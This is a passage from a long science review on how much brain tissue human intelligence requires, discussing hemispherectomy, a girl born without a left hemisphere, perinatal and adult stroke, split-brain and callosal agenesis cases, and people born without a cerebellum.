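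To measure what half of the cortex contributes, researchers would need to know how each patient would have developed with two healthy hemispheres. They can't learn this from a test before surgery, even a prompt one, because the patient is already ill. Ronne, Khoshnood and Santoro (2026), in *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis*, describe a girl who took a full set of tests only 20 weeks after the disease began and scored in the low-average range overall. Nobody can say whether she had always been at that level or had already lost 10 or 15 points.

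Whether the operation helps is a separate question, and answering it requires a comparison with children who have the same disease but do not have surgery. Few studies make that comparison. *IQ changes after pediatric epilepsy surgery* (Schmidlechner, Zaddach and colleagues, 2023) pooled 57 studies of 2,593 children who had any kind of epilepsy surgery, including smaller operations. IQ rose by an average of 2.5 points. Only four of the studies had a comparison group without surgery. In the three that reported full IQ scores, the surgical groups gained about four points and the comparison groups lost about one, but the difference did not hold in every statistical check.

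A gain of 2.5 points could come partly from having taken the test before. Children who stopped their epilepsy drugs gained about six points, and those who stayed on them gained two. If drugs and seizures had been impairing the healthy hemisphere, an operation could take away several points of real ability and restore about as many by letting that hemisphere work properly, so the score would barely change. The small average change in the Hopkins series may be the net result of such a loss and gain, but nobody has yet measured the two effects separately.

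Healthy siblings would be an imperfect but practical comparison group. They share half of a patient's genes on average, and usually the same home and schools. The gap between patients and siblings would be an estimate of the combined effect of the disease, the drugs and the lost hemisphere. For patients with Rasmussen encephalitis, school results from before the first seizure could help check the estimate.

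## Early loss compared with the same loss in adults

Some people lose a hemisphere or a lobe before birth and never have a seizure. Their test scores are easier to interpret than those of surgical patients, because their remaining tissue has not been exposed to years of epilepsy and drugs. Two of the main studies also tested healthy siblings for comparison, which the surgical studies did not. Adults who lose the same tissue, usually to a stroke, differ from both groups because their brains had already developed to use it.

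### A girl born without a left hemisphere

*Language development and brain reorganization in a child born without the left hemisphere* (Asaridou, Demir-Lira and colleagues, 2020) describes a girl from a Chicago study of how children learn to talk, which followed her from 14 months to 14 years of age. The artery that should have supplied her left hemisphere closed early in the pregnancy, and fluid filled the space where the hemisphere would have been. Her left basal ganglia and most of her left thalamus were also missing, but her cerebellum was normal. Doctors call the condition hemihydranencephaly, and the team knew of only nine earlier cases.

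The study compared her with 64 typically developing children and with the published norms for each test.

| Ability | Her results |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | In the bottom quarter of the group at 13 of 16 tests, but average by the norms from age four and a half |
| Grammar | In the middle half of the group at 14 of 17 tests |
| Understanding written passages | Mostly average on short passages, weaker on long ones |
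| Handling the sounds of words | In the top quarter of the group every time |
| Reading single words | Mostly superior or very superior by the norms |
| Arithmetic and repeating digits | Mostly superior or very superior by the norms |
| Spatial puzzles and reasoning with patterns | Average |

At two and a half she understood far fewer words than other children, but she caught up during her school years. Her right hand stayed weak, and when examined at ten months, she could not see the right half of her visual field.

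Her remaining hemisphere measured 547 cubic centimetres, against an average of about 500. Asaridou and colleagues call this very large, but it is one standard deviation above the mean, and roughly one child in seven has a right hemisphere at least that large. Her total hemisphere volume was about 55% of the average for a child her age. Her spatial scores were normal, so she showed no sign of crowding.

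Her younger brother did better than she did on vocabulary, grammar and reading comprehension. Asaridou and colleagues infer that she would have had high academic potential with a whole brain, and that an average score may be a loss for someone from her family. That seems likely, though ordinary siblings often differ by ten IQ points or more, so one brother's scores give only a rough estimate of what hers would have been.

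She also had advantages that many children with brain damage lack. Her mother had a graduate degree, and the girl had physiotherapy from seven months and speech therapy from two and a half years. Earlier reports of the condition are less encouraging, with language delays in four of the six children whom doctors had assessed for them. However, one of the four had seizures, and two were under three when first tested, an age at which this girl was also behind.

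The nearest adult equivalent is a right-handed man known as E.C. Surgeons removed his left hemisphere in the 1960s, when he was 47, because of a tumour. Afterwards he could swear and sing familiar songs, but he could rarely put together a sentence of his own. He understood more than he could say and regained some speech over the following months. A tumour patient is not an ideal comparison, but nothing about the tumour explains why his language was so much worse than the girl's. A likelier explanation is that he had used his left hemisphere to speak for more than 40 years.

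### EG and the left temporal lobe

EG, the woman who grew up without a left temporal lobe, learned of its absence at 25 from a brain scan during treatment for depression. *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas* (Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues, 2022) reports the tests that Fedorenko's group gave her in her fifties. On a short intelligence test she scored 122 overall and 130 on the verbal part (98th percentile). Her non-verbal result was in the 79th percentile, equivalent to an IQ of about 112. She also scored 97.6 on a test for aphasia (loss of language through brain damage), which doctors diagnose at scores below 93.8.

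To find EG's language areas, the group scanned her while she read sentences and strings of made-up words. Areas that respond more to the sentences process meaning and grammar. Hers were in the right temporal and frontal lobes, and they responded at least as strongly as the left-sided areas of 145 other people.

EG's left frontal lobe is intact, but it showed no extra response to sentences in either of two sessions three years apart. It responded normally when she did hard sums. Tuckute and colleagues conclude that the frontal language areas need the temporal ones on the same side in order to form. That is plausible, but the left frontal lobe may also not have been needed once her right hemisphere was handling language. Scans of one person can't distinguish between these explanations.

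EG is an unusual volunteer because she has a graduate degree and contacted MIT herself after reading a newspaper article about its brain research. She also complains about experts who reason from averages. Several health professionals told her she should not have more than a fifth-grade vocabulary, and they "seemed disappointed, even angry" that she did.

Adults who lose the back of the left temporal lobe typically cannot follow speech, and what they say may be fluent but make little sense. Surgeons who treat epilepsy in adults often remove the front of the lobe but avoid the language areas further back.

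Wang, Tuckute and colleagues (2026) studied both EG and the Chicago girl in a preprint, *The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical inputs*. EG's cerebellar response to language had shifted to the left more strongly than in 73 of 74 comparison adults. But part of the right cerebellum still responded in both of them, even though that side works mainly with the left cortex. The cerebellum may therefore develop some language areas without input from the opposite cortex, though they have no evidence that either person needs those areas to speak or understand.

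### Strokes at birth, in childhood and in adulthood

About one newborn in 4,000 has a stroke caused by a blocked artery, often the left middle cerebral artery, which supplies the usual language areas. Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022), in *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, tested 15 people who had a stroke in that artery around birth and 12 of their healthy siblings. The participants were aged 9 to 29, and each stroke had destroyed at least a third of the area the artery supplies.

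In the scanner, participants heard sentences such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" and pressed a button if the sentence was true. The stroke group got 95% right and their siblings 97%, a difference that could easily be chance. On four other language tests, the groups differed only on the easiest, where the scores were 98% and 99.7%. The groups did equally well even on sentences with one clause inside another.

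All the siblings processed the sentences mainly on the left. Fourteen of the 15 stroke participants processed them mainly on the right, in areas that mirror the usual ones, and the exception had one of the two smallest strokes. Many of the 14 still had healthy tissue on the left that looked sufficient for some language processing, but language had moved to the right as a whole.

These results come from a favourable group. Newport and colleagues excluded people with hard-to-treat seizures, premature birth or other serious illness, and chose tests that required little memory or planning. Most participants processed information a little slowly and had slightly reduced short-term memory. Georgetown University Medical Center's *After Stroke in an Infant's Brain* (2022) reports that some were honours students and others had or were working towards master's degrees.

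Less selective studies find more problems. In *Visuo-perceptual Abilities in Children With Perinatal Arterial Ischemic Stroke and Associated White Matter Microstructure* (2025), children who had a stroke around birth but no lasting trouble with movement scored lower than other children on reading and visual perception. According to *From brain injury to classroom*, a 2025 review, attention problems after such a stroke can last into adolescence. So a child may develop normal grammar and still find school harder than a sibling does.

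Adults do much worse with language. In 2004 Pedersen, Vinter and Olsen reported on 203 people with aphasia after a first stroke. A year later, about 60% of those they could re-examine still had it, usually in a milder form. That group included people with small strokes, so the figure is presumably higher for strokes as large as those in Newport and colleagues' study. The right hemisphere sometimes helps adults recover, but *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody in the right perisylvian cortex after perinatal stroke* (2024) describes this ability as limited.

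The effects of a stroke in childhood fall between those of a stroke around birth and those of a stroke in adulthood. *From Broca and Wernicke to the Neuromodulation Era*, a 2019 review, notes that language tends to stay on the left after a childhood stroke, as in healthy people, and tends to move to the right only after a stroke around birth. *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language* (2024) found lasting language deficits in people who had damage to one hemisphere, left or right, in childhood or adolescence, even though none had epilepsy.

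Uchida, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Outcomes in Pediatric Arteriovenous Malformation with Cerebral Hemorrhage*, followed 20 Japanese children who had a brain haemorrhage between the ages of six and 16. All had been in mainstream classes. Six of the ten with left-sided bleeding developed aphasia. The children's best IQ scores over the next few years averaged 82, and only eight of the 20 returned to their expected educational path.

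These children differ from Newport and colleagues' participants partly because of how the two groups were recruited. Uchida and colleagues drew their patients from a rehabilitation centre, which a child who recovered fully might never have visited, while Newport and colleagues screened out complicated cases. A haemorrhage also damages the brain differently from a blocked artery. But these factors probably don't explain the whole difference in language. Six of the ten children with left-sided bleeding had aphasia, while the participants who had a left-sided stroke at birth had scores that matched their siblings'.

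### The corpus callosum, missing or cut

The corpus callosum consists of about 250 million fibres and contains hardly any neuron bodies, so its loss removes connections but leaves the processing tissue on both sides in place. Surgeons sometimes cut it in people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading between the hemispheres.

*New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes the best-known split-brain effect, which Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga discovered in the 1960s. A patient who holds a comb in the right hand with their eyes closed can name it, because the sensation reaches the left hemisphere, which controls speech. If the comb is in the left hand, the sensation reaches only the right hemisphere, and the patient cannot say what the object is but will comb their hair with it when asked to use it.

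Cutting the corpus callosum hardly changes IQ scores. Of the two most studied patients from Sperry's group, one scored about 106 after surgery and the other about 77, both similar to their earlier scores. Gazzaniga has long maintained that the speaking hemisphere keeps its verbal IQ and its ability to solve problems, which is surprising if a person normally thinks with both halves together. Memory does seem to get worse. The patients had severe epilepsy before surgery, so, as with hemispherectomy, their stable scores do not show what the operation would do to a healthy person.

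Roughly one baby in 4,000 is born without a corpus callosum. Most who grow up without other serious abnormalities can name an object they feel with either hand. Scans of some of them show unusual bundles of fibres that connect the left and right parietal lobes through the midbrain and the underside of the front of the brain. Age also matters when surgeons cut the corpus callosum. In 1991 Maryse Lassonde and colleagues in Montreal found that people who had this operation as young children did better than people who had it later on tasks that require the hemispheres to share information.

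The intelligence of people born without a callosum ranges from severe disability to well above average. D'Antonio and colleagues pooled the available studies in 2016 and found that about three-quarters of children with no callosum and no other visible abnormality developed normally, while about 8% were severely disabled. The adults psychologists have studied in most detail typically have IQs between about 80 and 120, but the lower limit is largely due to selection, since psychologists often exclude people who score below 80.

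Even these adults tend to struggle with problems that are both new and complicated. Warren Brown and Lynn Paul, who have tested many of them, list this as one of three core difficulties, along with slow thinking and poor transfer of information between the hemispheres. On pattern puzzles, people without a callosum may do well on easy items but fall behind as the number of rules grows. They also tend to miss the point of proverbs and of jokes that depend on a story. A familiar task can run largely within one hemisphere, but an unfamiliar one probably draws on more of the brain, which would explain why they have trouble with new problems.

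Early loss of the callosum may harm reasoning more than late loss, because a person whose callosum is cut at 30 has two hemispheres that have worked together for decades. But whatever stopped the callosum from forming may also have disturbed other connections in the brain. Most split-brain research has also concentrated on what passes between the hemispheres, so similar difficulties with reasoning could have gone unnoticed in those patients.

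The adult brain can also adapt if the cut is incomplete. Tyler Santander and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), studied adults who had had the operation. In one man, the surgeon had to stop early and left about a centimetre of fibres at the back. The team expected little besides some visual information to pass between his hemispheres. Six years after the operation, they found no sign of disconnection, and activity in his two hemispheres was as well synchronised as in people with an intact callosum. Signals from the front of his brain seemed to take an unusual route towards the back, where the remaining fibres cross.

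Results differed in other patients with a remnant at the back, who could transfer what they saw but not what they felt. Perhaps their remnants were smaller, or they were tested too soon after surgery, before the brain had rerouted the signals. Miller, a co-author of the 2025 study, suspects that most of the change happens in the first year, and the team has begun to follow patients over time. The man with the centimetre of fibres shows that a small remnant can be enough, but it is still unclear how small it can be or how often this happens.

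### Does earlier damage do less harm?

In *Revisiting Lenneberg's Hypotheses About Early Developmental Plasticity*, Newport, Landau and colleagues trace the idea of early plasticity to Margaret Kennard's work in 1940. Kennard found that monkeys whose motor cortex was damaged in infancy moved better than monkeys with the same damage in adulthood. In the 1960s L. S. Basser and Eric Lenneberg used patient histories to make a similar case for human language. The rule that earlier damage does less harm became known as the Kennard principle.

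The psychologist Donald Hebb argued in the 1940s that early brain damage could harm intelligence more than the same damage in an adult, because adults can rely on what they have already learned, while infants still have to learn it.

Later studies of IQ often support Hebb. In 2009 Vicki Anderson and colleagues in Melbourne compared 164 children who had suffered brain damage at different ages, from before birth to late childhood. Those whose damage occurred before age two scored lowest on almost every ability tested, while those injured later scored closer to normal. The causes of damage also varied with age, and malformations were common in the earliest group, so age cannot explain all of the difference. Still, the pattern is clearly the opposite of what the Kennard principle predicts if it applies to intelligence in general.

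Damage deep in the brain seems especially harmful early in life. Asaridou and colleagues cite a 2010 study of childhood stroke in which damage beneath the cortex did more harm when it happened around birth than later. Wang and colleagues note that damage to the cerebellum also harms language more when it happens earlier.

A deficit can also take years to appear. In 2005 Susan Levine and her colleagues reported that children with early damage to one hemisphere had lower IQs after the age of seven than they had before. Because IQ is a ranking against others of the same age, a child's IQ can fall while the child is still learning if the others learn faster. Testing these children at five may therefore underestimate the deficit.

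The Chicago study also included three girls who had large left-sided strokes late in their mothers' pregnancies. They had no history of seizures, their families were about as well off as the first girl's, and they had lost less tissue than she had. Yet during their school years they scored in the borderline to low-average range. Asaridou and colleagues think the first girl's earlier loss gave her brain a better chance to reorganise. Her family's abilities might also explain the difference, and the team had chosen her for closer study partly because her language had developed so well.

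Experiments on rats make the timing explanation more credible. Bryan Kolb and colleagues removed frontal cortex from rats at different ages. Rats that lost it before birth did well, those that lost it in the first few days of life did very badly, and those that lost it a few days later recovered better than adults. The outcome depended on what the brain was doing at the time, such as producing neurons, moving them into place or connecting them. If human brains have similar phases, two children injured a few months apart could have very different prospects.

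These findings are compatible if the Kennard principle applies only to some abilities and some kinds of damage. It holds well for language after damage to one side of the cortex, because the healthy side can substitute. Damage that is deep, widespread or on both sides leaves no such substitute, and a young child then has to learn everything with a brain that learns less well.

### How other tissue takes over

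In small children, both hemispheres take part in understanding sentences. As they grow up, the left becomes dominant and the right contributes less. Newport and colleagues think this early sharing makes recovery possible. If the left side fails while the right is still involved, the right continues to develop a skill it has already begun to learn. Once language has moved almost entirely to the left, which may take only a few years, the right has much less to build on. This would explain why E.C. at 47, and even many schoolchildren, recover so much less than newborns.

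In most people, the right-hemisphere counterparts of the language areas are used to recognise emotion in a speaker's voice, although they are sometimes described as unused. Newport and colleagues played participants sentences such as "Dad made pot roast for dinner" in a happy, sad or angry tone, and the stroke group judged the tone as accurately as their siblings did. In the stroke group, the right hemisphere processed both tone and grammar, in neighbouring patches that overlapped surprisingly little. It had evidently taken on grammar without any loss in recognising emotion that these tests could detect.

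A takeover also depends on connections. A baby's brain forms far more synapses (the junctions between neurons) than it will keep. At age one or two, their density in parts of the frontal cortex is about 50% higher than in adults. The brain then removes many of them and tends to keep the ones in regular use. Damage during this period can change which ones remain.

The best-understood human example is movement. At birth, each motor cortex has fibres running to both sides of the spinal cord. These fibres compete, and normally those from the opposite hemisphere come to control each hand while most of the same-side fibres withdraw. If one hemisphere is damaged around birth, the healthy one can keep its same-side fibres and control both hands. But the hand on the same side as the healthy hemisphere usually remains clumsy, with a useful grasp at best and poor control of single fingers. After early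 damage, then, movement is preserved much less completely than language. None of the known children with hemihydranencephaly recovered normal movement on the weak side.

It is harder to show that new or thicker connections are responsible for good language. In the Chicago girl, the right arcuate fasciculus, the language bundle that Bisten and colleagues measured in surgical patients, took up a far larger share of the hemisphere than in typical children. Its main segment was more than six standard deviations above average. Asaridou and colleagues believe that the bundle grew to compensate for the missing hemisphere. But her brother, who has both hemispheres, was also more than four standard deviations above average on the right, so at least part of the difference probably runs in the family. Studies of groups provide better evidence. In *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old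 Children with Perinatal Arterial Ischemic Stroke Predict Language Production*, for example, changes on the right were related to how well the children spoke.

Some abilities may require the remaining hemisphere to take over very little. Maallo, Granovetter and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale resculpting of cortical circuits in children after surgical resection*, studied nine young people who had had part or all of the cortex on one side removed, mostly in areas that process vision. Their ability to recognise things was largely normal, although five had been 13 or older at the operation. Both hemispheres recognise objects in healthy people, so the patients could rely on skills that the remaining side had before surgery. More often than in other children, activity in one network on that side rose as activity in another fell. Maallo and colleagues suggest that this might help the networks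 keep their functions separate in a smaller space, but they did not test this directly.

Researchers dispute how far the young brain can go beyond its existing abilities. Experimenters have rerouted the visual fibres of newborn ferrets into the part of the brain that normally processes sound, and the animals could then use that part to detect light. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) argues that forced rewiring in a laboratory is weak evidence of what happens after natural damage. Many children who have strokes around birth have lifelong problems with movement and thinking, but most should do well if young cortex could readily take on any job.

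The human language data suggest that plasticity is limited. In Newport and colleagues' study, language almost always developed in the usual areas or in the matching areas of the opposite hemisphere. The visual cortex and the rest of the parietal lobe did not take over language, even though they were healthy and a newborn does not yet use them for most of what an adult does. Newport and colleagues conclude that only certain areas are suited to language. If a child lost those areas in both hemispheres, probably no other area could take over.

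### Developing an ability and keeping it

An adult who had a stroke in the left temporal lobe needed that tissue to keep a skill already stored there, but EG's case shows that a person can acquire the same skill without it. Maps of adult brain damage therefore show where abilities are located in a trained brain, but they are much weaker evidence of which tissue those abilities require. They can easily make the requirement look larger than it is, because an adult may lose all useful speech after losing a piece of cortex that a newborn could have done without.

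Early loss can also be worse than the same loss in adults, because some tissue may matter more for building an ability than for using it. If Tuckute and colleagues are right, the frontal language areas can't form without the temporal ones, but an adult's frontal areas remain when the temporal ones are damaged. The callosum may be similar, if the hemispheres must be connected to learn how to handle complex problems but can work fairly well apart afterwards. Normal reasoning in an adult who has lost such a part therefore doesn't prove that a child could develop it without that part.

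The Chicago girl provides the firmest figure for the total amount of tissue needed. She learned to talk, read and calculate with about 55% of the usual hemisphere volume, so the other 45% is not strictly required for average or better scores on these tests. Unlike the surgical patients, she never had the missing hemisphere, so it could not have contributed to her early learning. The gap between her and her brother suggests that it would still have been useful.

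When another part of the brain takes over an ability early in life, the ability moves but has no backup. EG's language now depends on the right side of her brain as heavily as most people's depends on the left. A right-sided stroke that would leave most adults able to talk could take away her speech, and at her age she would probably recover no better than anyone else.

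## People born without a cerebellum

People born without a cerebellum, a condition called cerebellar agenesis, have only about 17 billion neurons in their brains, a fifth of the usual number. No other known condition leaves people able to hold a conversation with such a large share of their brain's neurons missing. The condition is extremely rare, but the few known cases are important evidence for any estimate of how many neurons intelligence requires.

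### A woman with no cerebellum at all

In 2015 Yu and colleagues in China published *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis*, about a 24-year-old woman who had gone to hospital with dizziness and nausea. Scans showed only fluid where her cerebellum should have been. According to her mother, nobody could understand her speech until she was six, and she did not walk alone until she was seven. She had since married and had a daughter. Her doctors found mild to moderate problems with movement and slightly slurred speech, but she understood words normally. They considered her mental impairment mild but published no IQ score.

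Wu, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Absence of associative motor learning and impaired time perception*, tested a 26-year-old woman who is apparently the same patient. They tried to teach her to blink at a signal that came just before a puff of air to the eye. This is one of the simplest associations psychologists know how to teach, and rabbits can learn it. The woman had learned to talk, but she had not learned this association after a week of training. She also misjudged time. When she tried to reproduce an interval, she made it too long if it was under a second and too short if it was longer.

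### The other living cases

Wu and colleagues counted only eleven published cases in living people. Most of these people have a small piece of cerebellum left, often part of the vermis, the strip that joins its two halves. This was true of both adults in Gelal and colleagues' *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016). An older report, *Cerebellar agenesis* (1998), describes a man with even less. But in *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (2021), Leck and Pickett found no remnant in two Canadians, an accountant and a retired mechanic.

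Only a few people born without a cerebellum have been tested thoroughly. *Role of the cerebellum in high stages of motor planning hierarchy* (Casartelli, Federici and colleagues, 2017) gives IQ scores for an Italian man known as R.G. *Life without a cerebellum* (Lemon and Edgley, 2010), a critical commentary on the subject, summarises a range of tests taken by a German patient, H.K. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* (Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues, 2022) reports ten years of follow-up on a girl and reviews earlier cases. The best account of daily life is NPR's radio profile of Jonathan Keleher, *A Man's Incomplete Brain Reveals Cerebellum's Role In Thought And Emotion* (2015).

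| Person | Age | Cerebellum left | Intelligence and schooling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese woman | 24–26 | None | Mild impairment, no IQ published | Yu and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |
| Accountant | 55 | None | Delayed in infancy, no tests reported | Leck and Pickett |
| Retired mechanic | 70 | None | Left school after fifth grade, no tests reported | Leck and Pickett |
| Jonathan Keleher | 33 | None | Office job, trouble with abstract thought | NPR |
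| R.G. | 48 | Very small remnant | IQ 69 (verbal 65, performance 82) | Casartelli and colleagues |
| H.K. | 59 | Small remnants | Mild to moderate deficits in IQ, memory and planning; never learned to read | Lemon and Edgley |
| Man | 61 | Part of vermis | Moderate intellectual disability | Gelal and colleagues |
| Woman | 26 | Part of vermis | Mild intellectual disability | Gelal and colleagues |
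| Man | 22 | Minute remnants | Typical development, according to a later review | *Cerebellar agenesis*; Costanzo and colleagues |
| Woman | 58 | Near-total absence | No intellectual disability | Costanzo and colleagues |
| Girl | 5–15 | Several parts | Mild intellectual disability, then decline | Costanzo and colleagues |

The remnants don't seem to explain who did well. The four people with no cerebellum at all include an accountant and an office worker, while the 61-year-old man had part of his vermis and was severely impaired. The team that studied H.K. thought her remnants did little.

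The cause of the absence may matter more. According to Boltshauser (2004), a review of cerebellar anomalies, an injury before birth can destroy a developing cerebellum, and the result can be mistaken for a malformation. R.G. probably had an injury of this kind, and scans showed no damage to the rest of his brain beyond mildly enlarged ventricles. A faulty gene can disturb the cortex too. The girl whom Costanzo and colleagues followed had a malformed cortex and seizures, and by 15 she was taking antipsychotic and epilepsy drugs, so her decline is weak evidence about the cerebellum.

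R.G. is therefore the most useful case. He was severely delayed as a child, but *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) reports that he improved over many years. By 48 he could walk, talk, read, write and use the internet, and he had recently learned to cut out a shoe rack with a fretsaw and assemble it. Casartelli and colleagues asked him to pick up a small cube and put it in a container. Healthy people reach for the cube more slowly when the container is small, because they are already planning the harder second step. R.G. was clumsy, but he made the same adjustment.

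Poor movement doesn't explain R.G.'s low scores well, although people who doubt that the cerebellum contributes to thinking often blame it for low scores. Slow, unsteady hands should have hurt him most on the performance tasks, but he scored 17 points higher on those than on the verbal tasks, most of which have no time limit. His score of 69 may overstate his ability, since ten ordinary men of about his age averaged 114 on a short version of the same test. Missed schooling and late speech could still account for part of his low verbal score.

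### Claims of a normal life

The case of H.C., a London man who died in 1939 at 76, did much to spread the belief that people can live normally without a cerebellum. No one claimed his body, and the missing cerebellum was discovered when the body was dissected during a surgical examination. His brain went to the anatomy department at Cambridge, where teachers came to believe that he had moved normally. In one version of the story, he had carried bricks up to rooftops for a living. In 1994 the neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein called this a myth, because there was no evidence of how H.C. had moved and every well-described patient had obvious difficulties.

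A folder of notes that had belonged to J. D. Boyd, the anatomist who first described H.C.'s brain, later turned up in a garage, and his son published the contents in *Cerebellar agenesis revisited* (Boyd, 2010). H.C.'s death certificate gave his occupation as manual labourer. But a neurologist who examined him in hospital called him "a simple man" with slow, slurred speech and limited general knowledge. H.C. was at least 67 by then and had dementia, so the notes are poor evidence of what he had been like at 30. The neurologist also wrote that he could get around unassisted, but Lemon and Edgley point out that people with quite serious disabilities can do that.

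Other claims of normality are no better documented. NORD, an American organisation for people with rare diseases, says that intelligence "may be unaffected". The 58-year-old woman in the table is often cited as having no symptoms, but the original report was a two-page radiology paper. Scans can also mislead. *Non-functional alternative splicing caused by a Latino pathogenic variant* describes a boy whose CT scan suggested that he had no cerebellum, but a later MRI showed a very small one.

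Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, go too far in the other direction. They call normal functioning without a cerebellum a "neuromyth" and say that every well-studied patient had both motor and cognitive impairments. But one report they cite, Leck and Pickett's, includes no test of thinking. Doctors noticed that the accountant was delayed at the age of two and diagnosed cerebral palsy. She had poor balance and slurred speech all her life, but her job makes an intellectual disability seem unlikely. The mechanic's short education isn't strong evidence of cognitive impairment either, because his mother took him out of school.

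It is also unclear how typical the adults in published reports are. Many babies with the condition die, so the worst cases are missing among adults. But the accountant had her first brain scan because of back pain, and H.K. had hers because she suddenly lost her hearing, so others who manage this well may never find out they have the condition.

### The circuit and what it computes

The cerebellum repeats almost the same circuit across its whole surface. The Simons Foundation's *How the Cerebellum Learns to Learn* (2020) explains that signals arrive through mossy fibres and climbing fibres and eventually reach large, branching Purkinje cells. The mossy fibres lead first to granule cells, each of which combines its few inputs and passes the result to many Purkinje cells. Each Purkinje cell receives well over 100,000 connections from granule cells but only one climbing fibre.

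In the standard theory, which dates from around 1970, the climbing fibre's firing indicates an error. In the blinking experiment, the signal activates a particular set of granule cells, and the air puff then makes the climbing fibre fire. That weakens the connections from the granule cells that were active just before. After many repetitions, the signal makes the Purkinje cell go quiet. Purkinje cells normally hold back the neurons beneath them, so those neurons can now trigger a blink just before the puff arrives.

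This theory may also explain why the cerebellum needs so many neurons. With billions of granule cells, even similar situations activate different sets, and the circuit can attach a different correction to each. But each granule cell does very little. The human cerebellum has perhaps 15 to 30 million Purkinje cells, which together receive a few trillion connections from granule cells. Estimates of the number of connections in the cortex usually exceed 100 trillion. Someone without a cerebellum therefore lacks most of the usual neurons but probably only a few percent of the usual connections.

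Researchers disagree about what the circuit is for, but many think it builds internal models. Fiez and Stoodley describe forward models, which predict the result of a movement from a copy of the command, and inverse models, which compute the command needed for a desired movement. The same circuit might predict the next word in a sentence. Others emphasise timing, and *Decoding the Contributions of the Cerebellum as a Time Machine*, a consensus paper, treats the cerebellum as one of the main structures behind our sense of time. The two ideas overlap, because a useful prediction has to include when something will happen.

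Byrnes proposes that the cerebellum compensates for slow nerves. Feedback from the senses arrives too late to guide a fast movement, as a researcher explains in Scientific American's *How Does a Gymnast--Or Even a Fitness Walker--Keep From Falling?* In Byrnes's account, the cerebellum monitors signals in the brain and body, learns what usually precedes each one, and sends the signal early. He guesses that it contains about 300,000 small predictors, some of which speed up signals between parts of the cortex. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he calls the cerebellum a "massive workaround" for slow signals, which a computer with fast wiring would presumably not need.

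The idea is attractive and close to the forward-model theory, but Byrnes has not simulated it. It would explain why people without a cerebellum are slow and clumsy yet can still reason. Keleher, for example, wrecked his father's car at a busy junction soon after getting his licence because he could not take everything in fast enough. R.G.'s verbal IQ of 65 is harder to explain by delay, unless delays also interfere with learning.

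### What cerebellar damage does to thinking

The main evidence that the cerebellum contributes to thought comes from people born with a cerebellum that was later damaged. Schmahmann and Sherman (1998) examined 20 patients with damage confined to the cerebellum. They looked for problems that a doctor would notice in the clinic, because small differences on specialised tests had not persuaded sceptics. They found poor planning and abstract reasoning, trouble with spatial tasks, halting or ungrammatical speech, and flat or inappropriate emotions, a pattern they named the cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome. Schmahmann told NPR that the cerebellum "makes things better" but doesn't make them, and he thinks it refines thoughts the way it refines movements.

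Lemon and Edgley were not convinced, because someone who has to concentrate on sitting upright has less attention for a test, and the deficits in these patients tend to be mild. Fiez and Stoodley, who agree with Schmahmann, concede that the evidence in adults is mixed. Cerebellar damage makes speech slow and badly timed but does not cause aphasia. They argue that patients may reach a normal score by using other brain tissue and still be worse at learning new things, which is plausible but hard to test with ordinary IQ tests.

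Early damage has clearer effects. Fiez and Stoodley report that children with malformed cerebellums often have lasting motor and cognitive problems, and that worse malformations generally go with worse outcomes. They say the same problems are common after premature birth and after treatment for medulloblastoma, a childhood cancer of the cerebellum. None of these groups shows the effects of cerebellar damage alone. Premature birth can harm the whole brain, and the cancer treatment often includes radiation.

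*Genetic Variant in GRM1 Underlies Congenital Cerebellar Ataxia* describes an exception, a man with an underdeveloped cerebellum who did not walk until he was four but had no obvious intellectual disability. His only reported score was 27 out of 30 on a short dementia screening test, which would not detect a moderately low IQ.

### Why damage can be worse than absence

Lemon and Edgley say that people born without a cerebellum have much milder problems than adults who suddenly injure theirs. The most likely reason is that the adult brain has come to rely on the cerebellum. Its other motor areas have never had to produce a smooth movement alone, whereas in someone like Keleher they have had decades of practice. Keleher had years of speech and physical therapy, and his father used to take him to the beach because he was more willing to try walking there.

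Children who stop speaking after surgery on a cerebellar tumour provide some support for this. Gomes and colleagues (2021) note that this mutism seems to be linked to damage to the main bundle of fibres leaving the cerebellum. R.G. can talk, though he has almost no cerebellum to send signals through that bundle. So it must matter that the children lost those signals suddenly, after learning to speak with them.

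A damaged cerebellum can also do harm by sending bad signals. In 1993 Mark LeDoux and colleagues removed the cerebellum from rats with an inherited disorder that twisted their bodies into abnormal postures, and the abnormal movements disappeared. It is not known how often a faulty cerebellum is worse than none in people.

However, the comparison is partly unfair because it sets adults' worst weeks after an injury against a lifetime of adaptation, and adults tend to improve in the following months. The advantage of people born without a cerebellum over injured adults is also mainly in movement. For intelligence the pattern looks reversed, since adults with cerebellar damage usually lose little, while most of the people in the table whose thinking was examined were impaired.

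### Dispensable for thought, useful for growth

The cerebellum is not strictly necessary for human-like intelligence. R.G. reads and plans ahead, Keleher lives alone and holds a job, and the Canadian accountant did skilled work with numbers. Seventeen billion neurons are enough for these abilities. But the only full IQ score in the table is 69, so there is no good evidence yet that a person can reach average intelligence without a cerebellum.

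The cerebellum probably matters more for acquiring intelligence than for using it. Keleher's sister says he had to be taught things that other people pick up automatically, such as how to speak clearly and show emotion. If the cerebellum helps the cortex learn from its mistakes, this would follow from Hebb's argument about early brain damage.

Poor movement might hold a child back in the same way, by limiting what the child can do and say. But children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease of the nerve cells that control the muscles, usually have normal intelligence, even though some never walk. Most talk at the normal age, though, so their normal intelligence doesn't rule out harm from years of unintelligible speech. A full IQ test of the accountant would help, because an average score would show that the cerebellum is not essential for normal intellectual growth either.

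## Which damage lowers intelligence in adults

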